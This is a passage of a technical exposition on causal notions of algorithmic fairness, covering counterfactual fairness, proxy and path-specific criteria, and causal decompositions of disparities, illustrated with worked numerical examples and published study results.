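A company that deletes race from its data practises what Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness. Their main example against it is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents, $Y$. Aggressive driving, $U$, causes accidents and also makes people more likely to choose red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. If $X$ measures how red a car is, the diagram is $A \to X \leftarrow U \to Y$, and a linear version is

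$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U.$$

Suppose the insurer fits a regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone. Writing $v_A$ and $v_U$ for the variances of $A$ and $U$, the coefficient of $X$ is

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\gamma v_U}{\alpha^2 v_A + \beta^2 v_U}.$$

Moving a driver from group $a$ to group $a'$ changes the prediction by $\lambda\alpha(a'-a)$, although the driver's aggressiveness is the same. If the insurer also includes $A$, the coefficients become $\gamma/\beta$ for $X$ and $-\alpha\gamma/\beta$ for $A$, and the prediction is

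$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}(\alpha A + \beta U) - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A = \gamma U.$$

The group has dropped out. For example, let $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, with two groups of equal size coded 0 and 1, and let $U$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Then $\lambda = 1/2$, and a driver of average aggressiveness gets these predictions:

| | Driver in group 0 | Same driver in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
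| Redness of car | 0 | 2 |
| Accident score predicted from the car alone | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accident score predicted from car and group | 0 | 0 |
| True accident score | 0 | 0 |

The second regression uses race to remove the part of a driver's taste in cars that is unrelated to aggressiveness, so two people with equally red cars can get different quotes. At a redness of 2, a driver from group 0 has an aggressiveness of 2 and a driver from group 1 has an aggressiveness of 0, so the insurer charges the first driver more. Kusner and colleagues don't consider this unfair, because the drivers are different people who happen to own similar cars, and neither would get a different quote as a member of the other group.

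Including the attribute works here because race has no effect on accidents. In another example, a university predicts success after graduation, and discrimination affects both students' grades and their later success. If success is $Y = \gamma U + \eta A$, where $A$ is gender and $U$ is an unobserved factor that gender doesn't affect, a regression on grades and gender predicts $\gamma U + \eta A$ and so reproduces the effect of discrimination. To be counterfactually fair, the university would have to estimate $U$ and predict from that alone.

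### When the recorded outcome is biased

The case for counterfactual fairness is strongest when the outcome in the data is a product of discrimination. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that wants to predict crime to allocate police. It has arrest records, which can miss people who committed crimes but were not caught. Because of segregated housing, race influences where people live, and police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol most.

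Suppose two groups of 1,000 people live in separate neighbourhoods, and 100 people in each group commit a crime. Police arrest 60 of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity and even equalized odds. But it would flag three times as many people in the first group, although both groups offend at the same rate. Its true positive rates for crimes, rather than arrests, would be 60% and 20%, but nobody can calculate those rates from arrest records.

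Kusner and colleagues would instead infer $U$, which in this example covers the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that influence both where people live and whether police arrest them. In linear form, with neighbourhood $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ and arrests $Y = \gamma U + \theta X$, a regression on neighbourhood and race predicts $(\gamma + \beta\theta)U + \alpha\theta A$. The last term is the effect of race through neighbourhood, and a counterfactually fair model leaves it out. The remaining term still predicts arrests rather than crimes, so people who live in a heavily patrolled area because of poverty keep a higher score even if they are no more likely to commit crimes.

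Under counterfactual fairness, even an accurately recorded outcome can be an unacceptable basis for a decision. Suppose an employer rejects a qualified person because of race, and that person, left without a job, defaults on a loan. The default would not have happened had the person belonged to another group. A bank that predicted defaults perfectly and refused loans on that basis would satisfy equalized odds, but its refusal of this person would be counterfactually unfair.

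Kusner and colleagues add that their approach makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant. The bank predicts the closest substitute for $Y$ that it can build from variables the group does not affect, rather than $Y$ itself. If the model is right, that substitute is independent of the group, so its base rates do not differ between groups. The conflict remains for anyone who judges the bank by actual defaults.

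One objection to the criterion is that a loan may harm an applicant who really is more likely to default. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper with three others, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that prejudiced customers may ruin a business however fairly the bank treated its owner. But he rejects the assumption that the applicant must bear the consequences of failure. Governments could offer funds or tax incentives to banks that make such loans, and universities could let struggling students transfer easily to a programme that suits them better. Silva's proposal concerns who should bear the losses from past and present discrimination, and a bank that adopts the criterion without such support would bear some of them itself.

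### The algorithm and its three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, needs training data and a causal model that the analyst supplies. It works as follows.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of $U$ from its distribution given that person's features and group.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, each containing one of those values.
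3. Fit a predictor that takes only $U$ and recorded non-descendants of $A$ as inputs, and choose it to predict $Y$ as accurately as possible.
4. For a new person, infer $U$ from the features and group, and report the average prediction.

Features that the attribute affects, such as test scores, serve only as evidence about $U$. Inferring $U$ also requires knowing the person's group, because the same test score suggests a different $U$ for someone who faced obstacles than for someone who did not.

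How much the analyst has to assume depends on which variables the predictor uses. The paper distinguishes three levels:

- Level 1 uses only recorded non-descendants of the attribute. The analyst has to know which variables those are, but needs no equations. In many problems there are few or none, because race and sex affect so much of a person's life.
- Level 2 adds hidden variables, such as knowledge, that influence the recorded ones with some randomness. Their existence and role have to come from expertise in the subject.
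- Level 3 assumes that the recorded and hidden variables together determine everything exactly. In the usual version, each feature equals a function of its causes plus an error term, and the predictor uses the error terms. This extracts the most information and requires the strongest assumptions.

### The law school study

The paper tests levels 2 and 3 on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The aim is to predict a student's first-year average grade from an entrance exam (the LSAT) and undergraduate grades, with race and sex as protected attributes. Kusner and colleagues believe that both attributes affect all three measures, so level 1 leaves no inputs for the prediction.

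Their level 2 model has a hidden variable, knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. Knowledge, race and sex all influence college grades, exam scores and first-year grades. The researchers estimated each student's knowledge and predicted first-year grades from that estimate alone, a method they call Fair K. For level 3, they used race and sex to predict college grades and exam scores, subtracted these predictions from the actual values, and predicted first-year grades from the differences. They call this method Fair Add. They trained each model on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

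| Model | Inputs to the final prediction | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of college grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors are about 5% and 6% higher than the full model's. These differences may look small partly because no model does well on this dataset. Silva notes that the records have a lot of noise relative to signal.

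The researchers tested for fairness by assuming that the knowledge model was true, fitting it to the data, and using it to generate students with their actual race and sex and versions of them with a different race or sex. The full model's predictions changed noticeably with race but hardly at all with sex. The unaware model showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. The researchers attribute the result for sex to its weak link with scores. The estimated weights for college grades were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and those for the LSAT were 1.1 for both.

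This test shows how unfair ordinary regressions would be if the knowledge model were true. It cannot show that real students would have had the grades the model gives them if their race had been different, and Fair K would pass such a test by construction. Kusner and colleagues reply that machine learning researchers normally assess causal methods on simulated data that obey the assumptions, to see how the methods perform with limited samples. This reasonably defends the experiment, but a law school deciding whether to use Fair K needs to know whether the assumptions hold.

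The choice of assumptions can greatly change how individual students are ranked. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, ranked 40 black students from the same survey with several predictors, including three based on counterfactual fairness. Silva reports that those three agreed poorly with one another and considers this unsurprising, since the data are noisy and each predictor filters them under different assumptions. But an applicant's rank would depend on which untested model the school had picked.

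The survey also leaves out everyone who never got into law school. Silva discusses a related objection by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who imagine an applicant whose disability halves their study time. Anyone who still manages to apply is probably exceptional, yet a counterfactually fair predictor might treat them as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies by comparing two applicants with the same grades, only the first of whom has the disability. The first would have had grades at least as good without the disability, while the second would have had grades no better with it. A predictor that gives positive weight to both actual and counterfactual grades therefore ranks the first applicant at least as high. This works only if the model captures how much the disability lowers grades. A model fitted only to people who managed to apply could easily underestimate that effect,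 because the data exclude those whom the disability held back most.

### Why an individual counterfactual and not an average effect

A weaker causal criterion would require only that the attribute's average causal effect on the prediction be zero. That effect is easier to estimate because it does not require knowing what would have happened to any one person. Kusner and colleagues reject this criterion because it permits large injustices that balance out. Suppose belonging to group 1 raises the chance of a loan from 30% to 70% for half of all applicants and lowers it from 70% to 30% for the other half. The average effect is zero, even though group membership changes every applicant's chance by 40 percentage points. Kusner and colleagues point out that anyone who defends the average criterion by saying such balancing does not occur in practice is also making a counterfactual claim.

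They acknowledge that their own criterion relies on structural equations, which are in general unfalsifiable. Even with experimental data on every variable, infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They advise analysts to test what they can and treat the rest as "conjectures formulated according to the best of our knowledge".

Silva gives an example of an assumption that no experiment could test. Each applicant would have a test score of $X_0$ as a member of group 0 and $X_1$ as a member of group 1. Both scores are normally distributed, with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$ in group $a$. A school predicts success from how far applicants are above or below their own group's average:

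$$\hat Y = \frac{X-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

Whether this is fair depends on the correlation $\rho$ between $X_0$ and $X_1$, which nobody can measure because each applicant has only one of the two scores. Suppose someone in group 0 is one standard deviation above average. If $\rho = 1$, they would also be one standard deviation above average in group 1, and the prediction is fair. If $\rho = 0.5$, their standardised score in group 1 would average only 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87, and the prediction is unfair. Any data we could collect would be the same in both cases. The data also satisfy statistical parity in both, which is part of Silva's reply to Rosenblatt and Witter. Fair Add assumes that a student's residual would carry over unchanged to another race or sex, much as $\rho = 1$ does for the scores here.

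Researchers therefore choose between a weak guarantee that they can sometimes check and a strong one that depends on assumptions they cannot check. Kusner and colleagues show that a zero average effect does not ensure fairness to individuals, but they do not show that anyone can establish such fairness in a real case.

Plečko and Bareinboim question whether the definition is about individuals. It equates two probability distributions for people with the same record, and those people could in principle swap predictions while the distributions stayed equal. Silva answers that this happens only in contrived cases, such as when independent random noise enters the prediction in each group. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, show that the individual and distributional readings coincide whenever a person's features and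 group determine $U$ exactly.

In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, which is harder to dismiss, an employer pays people according to performance but adds one unit of salary for members of gender 1, whose performance is one unit lower because of their gender. The two effects cancel for every employee, so nobody's salary would be different if their gender were, and the pay rule is counterfactually fair even though the employer uses gender directly to set pay. Silva replies that the criterion is meant for deciding what information a new predictor may use, not for judging existing salaries. That is a reasonable reading of the 2017 paper, but auditors now use the criterion to examine existing systems, where such cancellation could mislead them.

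### What newer methods have changed

One line of work has reduced the loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is a weighted average of two ordinary ones: the best prediction for the person as they are, and the best prediction for the same person in the other group, with all the features they would have had there. The weights are the groups' shares of the population. The proof assumes that $U$ is independent of the group and that features and group determine it exactly. Under squared error, the unavoidable loss is

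$$\mathrm{Var}(A)\; E_U\!\left[\big(E[Y \mid U, A=1] - E[Y \mid U, A=0]\big)^2\right].$$

If the groups are of equal size and membership shifts everyone's expected outcome by $d$, the loss is $d^2/4$. In the red car example, the loss is zero because race does not affect accidents. Zhou and colleagues also show that small errors in estimating people's counterfactual features cause only small amounts of unfairness, as long as small changes in those features do not sharply change the prediction.

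*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects the output of an existing model without retraining it. The method ranks each student among members of the same group with the same estimated ability, then assigns the grade that students of that rank and ability receive on average across the groups. On the law school data, its error was 5.4% above that of the uncorrected model, and 0.9% of the original unfairness remained. The corresponding figures for Fair K were 8.6% and 0.15%. The method holds only ability fixed and redraws other influences, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, so it preserves less of the individual than a full structural model would. The researchers also prove a bound on unfairness that falls roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as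 much data. They warn that the guarantee depends on the causal model, and that bias may persist if estimated ability still reflects group membership.

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, tried to do without a causal diagram from the user. They trained a neural network on about 1.5 million artificial data-generating processes. For each process, they computed outcomes with and without the protected attribute's influence, and the network learned to predict the uninfluenced outcomes from data containing the influenced ones. On the law school data, its predictions changed by less than 0.05 when the researchers switched a student's race, but they relied on an assumed diagram to work out how the switch would have changed the student's other features. The method is still limited by observational data, because the network gives the same answer to identical datasets even when different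 processes produced them. Its training included only processes in which nothing causes the protected attribute, so it relies on the designers' assumptions instead of the user's.

A more cautious approach is to report how much the answer depends on the diagram. Ten variables allow about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible diagrams (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, runs a causal discovery algorithm on many resampled versions of the data, subject to whatever the auditor already knows, and calculates how many decisions would change with the attribute under each diagram. In a test on artificial data, 100 resamples produced 327 candidate diagrams. Requiring the attribute to come before the other variables reduced this to 109 and made the estimates much more stable. Forbidding an arrow from the attribute to one of the features lowered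 the estimated unfairness and also gave a narrow range, so a narrow range does not show that the auditor's assumptions are right. The algorithm also relies on faithfulness. One way to deal with hidden confounding is to calculate bounds on unfairness instead of a single figure, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends counterfactual fairness to systems that output a set of possible answers, and *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to systems that learn to make a series of decisions.

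Some recent work keeps the name but drops most of the causal content. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run an existing model twice, once with each value of the protected attribute and all other features unchanged, and average the results. Across three standard datasets, this reduced the gap in approval rates by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. They count a model as counterfactually fair if its prediction stays the same when only the attribute changes, and acknowledge that this omits the causal role of $U$. The insurer that looked only at car colour would pass that test. Averaging could also undo a correct adjustment. The fair insurer's prediction in the numerical example is $X - 2A$, and averaging over both values of $A$ gives $X - 1$. The driver of average aggressiveness would then score −1 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, twice the gap that came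 from ignoring race.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) treats this kind of switch as a baseline that ignores causal effects on other features. It compares this baseline with a version in which a large language model rewrites each record to include any other changes the switch would cause. The resulting fairness score therefore depends on how well the language model judges which features the attribute affects.

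## Path-specific fairness, which bars only some effects of the attribute

Counterfactual fairness counts every influence of group membership on a decision as unfair, which many people find too strict. If a building firm tests applicants' strength, fewer women than men will pass, and a counterfactually fair firm would have to discount the part of each score that is due to sex. In the Berkeley case, the university would have to undo the effect of gender on which departments people applied to. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that if fewer women consider certain departments, society may be at fault and the university may not be discriminating.

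Under path-specific fairness, an analyst lists the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision, marks the ones they judge unfair, and requires only that the attribute have no effect along those. People disagree about which paths to mark, but the mathematics is the same whichever they choose.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways to decide which paths from the attribute to the decision are discriminatory. On the sceptical view, every path is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, a variable that the attribute affects and that should not influence the decision, such as a person's name. The difference matters most for variables that nobody has thought about, because a path through one of them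 counts as discrimination on the sceptical view but as harmless on the benevolent view.

The sceptical view yields causal versions of two metrics. If there are no resolving variables, the attribute must not affect the decision at all, a requirement that resembles statistical parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the requirement resembles equalized odds. Unlike the original metrics, these versions permit correlations that come from confounding.

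Experimenters cannot randomly assign people a race, but they can change a proxy for it, such as the name on an application. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore define proxy discrimination by an intervention on the proxy $P$. A score $R$ is free of proxy discrimination if it has the same distribution under $do(P=p)$ and $do(P=p')$ for any two values $p$ and $p'$.

Leaving the proxy out of the score is not enough if the proxy also affects other inputs. Suppose $P$ measures how strongly an applicant's name suggests membership of a minority, and $X$ is a rating from former employers, who react to names. A firm scores applicants with a weighted sum of the two:

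- Name: $P = \alpha_P A + N_P$
- Rating: $X = \beta P + \alpha_X A + N_X$
- Score: $R = \lambda_X X + \lambda_P P$

Here $N_P$ and $N_X$ are independent noise. The firm can cancel the influence of the name in four steps.

1. Set $P$ to a fixed value $p$ by intervention, which cuts its link with the group.
2. Substitute the equation for $X$ into the score, which gives $R = (\lambda_P + \lambda_X\beta)p + \lambda_X(\alpha_X A + N_X)$.
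3. Require that $R$ not depend on $p$. This holds only if $\lambda_P = -\lambda_X\beta$.
4. Use the score $R = \lambda_X(X - \beta P)$, and choose $\lambda_X$ to make it as accurate as possible.

If each extra point of $P$ lowers an applicant's rating by two points, $\beta$ is −2 and the score is $\lambda_X(X + 2P)$, which adds back two points for each point of $P$. Group membership still affects the score through $\alpha_X$, perhaps because of schooling, and this effect is acceptable on the benevolent view.

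If the firm estimates $\beta$ by regressing $X$ on $P$ alone, the slope will also reflect the group's other effects on $X$, because the group influences both variables. For example, if $\alpha_P = 1$, $\alpha_X = -1$, and $A$ and $N_P$ each have a variance of 1, the slope is −2.5 instead of −2, and the firm would overcompensate by half a point for every point of $P$. Including the group in the regression corrects the estimate in this example, where no other variable affects both the name and the rating.

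Removing unresolved discrimination takes more information. Suppose $P$ is a relevant qualification instead of a name, and the firm treats it as resolving. The firm wants to keep the influence of $P$ but remove the term $\lambda_X\alpha_X A$. With only $P$ and $X$ as inputs, it has to set $\lambda_X$ to zero, which also discards the qualification's legitimate influence on the rating. If the score may also use $A$, the firm can subtract $\lambda_X\alpha_X A$. A firm that hides group membership from its software may therefore be unable to remove the unfair influence without losing some of the fair influence.

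### Sending a change along one path

Labels on variables are sometimes too coarse because one variable can lie on both fair and unfair paths. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller analysis would assess each path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice and think their labels cover most cases.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, take the fuller approach and define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along forbidden paths. In one of their examples, a construction agency may test applicants' strength but should not penalise women for having children. A version with invented numbers has four variables: sex ($A$, 1 for women), a career break to raise children ($C$), passing the strength test ($T$) and being hired ($D$). Each variable can affect all the later ones:

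- $P(C=1) = 0.1 + 0.4A$
- $P(T=1) = 0.8 - 0.3A - 0.1C$
- $P(D=1) = 0.2 + 0.5T - 0.1C - 0.1A$

A man's chance of being hired is 58.5% and a woman's is 27.5%. To find how much of this difference comes through the path $A \to T \to D$, we change sex from male to female on that path and leave it as male everywhere else. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the general rule, which is to work through the variables in causal order, using the changed value of the attribute along the chosen paths and the original value along all others.

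1. Compute $C$ with $A=0$. The chance of a career break is 10%.
2. Compute $T$ with $A=1$ but with the career breaks from step 1. The chance of passing is $0.8 - 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.49$.
3. Compute $D$ with $A=0$, the career breaks from step 1 and the test results from step 2. The chance of being hired is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.49 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.435$.

The effect along this path is $0.435 - 0.585$, or minus 15 points. The same procedure gives the other effects.

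| Path | Effect on the chance of being hired |
|---|---|
| Sex → test → hired | −15 points |
| Sex → hired | −10 points |
| Sex → career break → hired | −4 points |
| Sex → career break → test → hired | −2 points |
| All paths together | −31 points |

The four effects add up exactly because the equations contain no interactions. If the agency accepts only the first path, the unfair effect is minus 16 points. (The formula that Nabi and Shpitser print for their example measures the effect along the strength-test path, which their text calls reasonable, so it appears to be a slip.)

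If the strength test is a resolving variable, Kilbertus and colleagues' definition permits every path through it, including the fourth, which begins with a career break. A path-specific criterion can forbid the fourth path and still permit the first. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* describes the opposite case, in which the attribute is allowed to influence a variable through an acceptable intermediary but not directly.

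A path-specific effect describes an outcome nobody could observe, because the applicant counts as a woman along some causal paths and as a man along others. Nabi and Shpitser compare it to a nicotine patch, which gives a person a smoker's exposure to nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. They also find the idea in US law. In 1996 a federal appeals court wrote that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser read this as a question about the direct effect of race, with the employee's qualifications held at the values they would have had without the change of race.

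Path-specific fairness requires that the average decision among people with similar features stay the same when their actual group is changed along the forbidden paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* notes that this becomes counterfactual fairness if the analyst forbids every path and compares people with identical features.

### Limiting unfair effects during training

Nabi and Shpitser want a model to learn from a "fair world", by which they mean the probability distribution closest to the real one in which the unfair effect is close to zero. In practice, they fit the model by maximum likelihood, with a limit on the estimated effect:

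$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_\alpha \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_l \le g(\mathcal{D}) \le \epsilon_u.$$

Here $\alpha$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the likelihood of the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $g$ is the estimate of the unfair effect. The user chooses the limits $\epsilon_l$ and $\epsilon_u$. Limits that require an effect in favour of a disadvantaged group would make the method a form of affirmative action.

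They first tested the method on the COMPAS data from Broward County, allowing race to affect predictions through prior convictions but not directly. In an unrestricted model, changing a defendant's race from white to black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. They then required this multiplier to lie between 0.95 and 1.05.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 67.8% |
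| Direct effect limited | 66.4% |
| Race left out | 64.0% |

The restricted model was more accurate than the one that left out race. However, the limit applies to an average, so the model may still have used race in ways that raised some defendants' scores and lowered others'.

The model describes the fair world, but new applicants come from the real one, so an applicant's career break and test result may already reflect unfair influences. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), a later paper on the same approach, also discusses this problem. Nabi and Shpitser deal with it by ignoring an applicant's actual values for any variable whose distribution the method may have altered, and averaging over the values that variable would take in the fair world. The construction agency would then give the same prediction to every woman of the same background, however strong she is.

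When they predicted incomes in the UCI Adult census data, they forbade the direct effect of sex and any effect through marital status. In the unrestricted model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times higher if she had been a man, with the marital status she would then have had. Limiting this effect cut accuracy from 82% to 72%, because the predictions could use only sex, age and nationality. Leaving out sex would have kept accuracy at 82%, but sex would still have influenced the predictions through marital status.

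### Correcting only the variables on unfair paths

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argue that averaging throws away too much. They keep each person's record and correct the variables that lie on unfair paths. Suppose the construction agency now measures years out of work to raise children ($C$) and a strength score ($T$), and computes a rating ($R$):

- $C = 1 + 2A + \varepsilon_C$
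- $T = 60 - 10A - C + \varepsilon_T$
- $R = 10 - 3A - 2C + 0.5T$

The terms $\varepsilon_C$ and $\varepsilon_T$ stand for everything else that matters about the applicant. The agency forbids the direct path and every path that begins with the career break, but permits the direct effect of sex on strength. It corrects the rating of a woman with four years out of work and a strength score of 50 as follows.

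1. Work out her individual terms from her record. Since $4 = 1 + 2 + \varepsilon_C$, the first is 1. Since $50 = 60 - 10 - 4 + \varepsilon_T$, the second is 4.
2. Recompute her years out of work with $A=0$, which gives $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$.
3. Recompute her strength score with the corrected career break. Sex may affect strength directly, so $A$ stays at 1 in this equation, and the result is $60 - 10 - 2 + 4 = 52$.
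4. Compute the rating from the corrected values, with $A=0$ in the last equation. It rises from 24 to 32.

The eight extra points equal the unfair effect, and a stronger woman would still get a higher rating than a weaker one. Like Fair Add in the law school study, this correction assumes that a person's individual terms would have been the same if their sex had been different.

Relationships in real data are rarely linear, and errors in the equations can bring the bias back. If sex affects career breaks in a way the equation omits, that effect ends up in $\varepsilon_C$, and the correction does not remove it. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replace the equations with neural networks, represent the individual terms as hidden variables, and penalise the model during training if those variables are distributed differently for men and women. They criticise Kusner and colleagues' method for lacking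 such a safeguard.

Chiappa and Gillam's results on the Adult data depended on how long they trained the model. Their corrected predictions were 80% accurate after 8,000 steps and 79% after 15,000, well above the 72% from Nabi and Shpitser's averaging method. After 20,000 steps accuracy fell to 74%, which they describe as no better than a dummy classifier. By that standard, the averaging method had learned almost nothing useful. These accuracies are all measured against people's actual incomes, which include the effects the methods are meant to remove, so some loss of accuracy is expected.

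For a clearer benchmark, they also altered the Berkeley data to add direct discrimination against women, then tried to remove it. A model that used only the department was right 67.9% of the time, the accuracy they were aiming for, and one that also used sex was right 71.6% of the time. Their corrected model was right 67.1% of the time, so the correction lost little legitimate information when the researchers knew the right diagram.

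### Splitting a disparity into three parts

An auditor who examines an existing system may want to know how much of a gap comes from each kind of path. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, derived a "causal explanation formula" for this purpose, and Plečko and Bareinboim built a general method on it. The method assumes the standard fairness model, a diagram with four groups of variables:

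- the protected attribute, $A$
- confounders, $Z$, which the attribute does not affect
- mediators, $W$, which the attribute may affect
- the decision, $D$

Arrows run from $A$ and $Z$ to $W$ and $D$, and from $W$ to $D$. A dashed line between $A$ and $Z$ represents unrecorded influences on both. The analyst has to sort the variables into groups but need not specify how those within a group affect one another, so the model is easier to draw up than a full diagram. Its strong assumptions are about the links it omits. Apart from the link between $A$ and $Z$, no hidden factor may affect variables in two different groups.

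Let $D_a$ be the decision a person would get if an intervention set the attribute to $a$. Let $D_{1,W_0}$ be the decision if the decider treated the person as a member of group 1 while the mediators kept the values they would have in group 0. The gap then splits as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(D=1 \mid A=1) - P(D=1 \mid A=0)
&= \underbrace{P(D_{1,W_0}=1 \mid A=0) - P(D_0=1 \mid A=0)}_{\text{direct}} \\
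&\quad + \underbrace{P(D_1=1 \mid A=0) - P(D_{1,W_0}=1 \mid A=0)}_{\text{indirect}} \\
&\quad + \underbrace{P(D_1=1 \mid A=1) - P(D_1=1 \mid A=0)}_{\text{spurious}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The formula starts with the actual acceptance rate of group 0 and ends with that of group 1, and the terms in between cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect and spurious parts with the opposite sign and subtract them, which gives the same result.

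Consider again the lender that accepted 40% of each group. It lowered every group 1 applicant's chance by 20 points, but more of group 1 had the favourable trait $Z$. If $Z$ is a confounder, such as having wealthy parents, the steps are:

| Applicants | Acceptance rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as they are | 40% | |
| Group 0, if the lender treated them as group 1 | 20% | Direct: −20 points |
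| The same, if their mediators also changed | 20% | Indirect: 0 |
| Group 1 as they are | 40% | Spurious: +20 points |

The second figure comes from applying group 1's acceptance rates to group 0, where a quarter of applicants have the trait: $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.20$.

When the standard fairness model holds, an auditor can compute every part from recorded data. The direct part, for example, is

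$$\sum_{z,w}\big[P(D=1 \mid A=1,z,w) - P(D=1 \mid A=0,z,w)\big]\,P(w \mid A=0,z)\,P(z \mid A=0).$$

This compares members of the two groups who have the same confounders and mediators, then averages the differences over the people in group 0.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to 2018 census data on US government employees, in which men earned about \$14,000 a year more than women. They estimated a direct effect of \$9,980 and an indirect effect of \$5,126 through family status, education and type of work. These add up to more than the gap, so the confounders (age, race and nationality) must have narrowed it slightly.

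"Direct" here means only that the effect does not pass through a recorded mediator. If the data omit seniority, any effect of sex that passes through seniority counts as direct. Nabi and Shpitser estimated that race, through the direct path, multiplied the odds of a high COMPAS score by 2.1, and they concluded that the tool was severely discriminatory. COMPAS did not take race as an input, but it did use family history and social status, which their diagram left out, so the figure may reflect those inputs.

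The split can also depend on whether the analyst first changes the mediators or the decider's treatment. The two orders give different results if the decider rewards the same qualification differently in each group. Plečko and Bareinboim propose averaging the results.

An average direct effect can hide discrimination in both directions. In one example, a start-up is 20 points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man with the same education, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half the applicants are young, so the average direct effect over all applicants is zero. Among female applicants, who are more often young, it is 3.6 points. An auditor sees the full 20 points only by looking at each age group separately.

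### Why training for parity leaves the parts in place

Plečko and Bareinboim's Fair Prediction Theorem concerns linear models that fit the standard fairness model, with each causal coefficient drawn at random between −1 and 1. For each model, it considers the linear prediction from $A$, $Z$ and $W$ that has the smallest squared error among those with no parity gap. The probability that this prediction's direct, indirect and spurious parts are all zero is zero. For any number of variables, there is also a positive tolerance that at least one of these parts exceeds in at least three quarters of the models.

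For example, suppose the only confounder, $Z$, is higher in group 1 by $\delta$ on average, and the outcome is $\beta Z$ plus noise. A developer predicts the outcome with $bZ + cA$.

1. The parity gap is $b\delta + c$. The spurious part is $b\delta$ and the direct part is $c$.
2. Parity requires only that the sum be zero, so $c = -b\delta$.
3. Among predictions that meet this condition, the most accurate has $b = \beta$, because $Z$ is informative about individuals within each group.
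4. The result is $\beta Z - \beta\delta A$, which has a spurious part of $\beta\delta$ and a direct part of $-\beta\delta$.

The developer has recreated the 40/40 lender by following a fairness rule. Both parts are zero only if $b$ and $c$ are both zero, and then everyone gets the same prediction. Parity is a single equation that many combinations of weights satisfy, and there is no reason to expect the most accurate of them to satisfy the several equations needed to make every part zero.

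Real coefficients are not drawn evenly between −1 and 1. The probability would still be zero under any other smooth distribution, although the three-quarters figure could change. A more serious limitation is that some real influences may be exactly absent, which a random draw never produces. If $\delta$ were zero in the example, there would be nothing to offset. The theorem also covers only linear models, and Plečko and Bareinboim conjecture that it extends further. To support the conjecture, they trained three standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, one that reweights the training data, one that constrains the learning process and one that adjusts the finished predictions. All three greatly reduced the parity gap, but the causal parts did not all go to zero.

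Path-specific fairness replaces the single parity condition with a separate condition for each part of the disparity that people consider unfair. If the developer in the example forbids only the direct effect, the best prediction is $\beta Z$, and a parity gap of $\beta\delta$ remains. If the developer also forbids the spurious effect, the prediction cannot use $Z$.

Judging each effect separately leads to a disagreement with counterfactual fairness. If $Z$ were a mediator, the prediction $\beta(Z - \delta A)$ would be counterfactually fair, because the direct and indirect effects cancel for every person. Fair Add works in much the same way. Chiappa and Gillam's correction also uses an offset, since the construction agency adds five points to every woman's rating to make up for the effect of career breaks. Plečko and Bareinboim's stricter criterion counts such an offset as a direct effect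 of group membership, while the other two criteria treat it as the decision-maker's way of removing an unfair influence. Data cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about what the prediction does.

### Age and other continuous attributes

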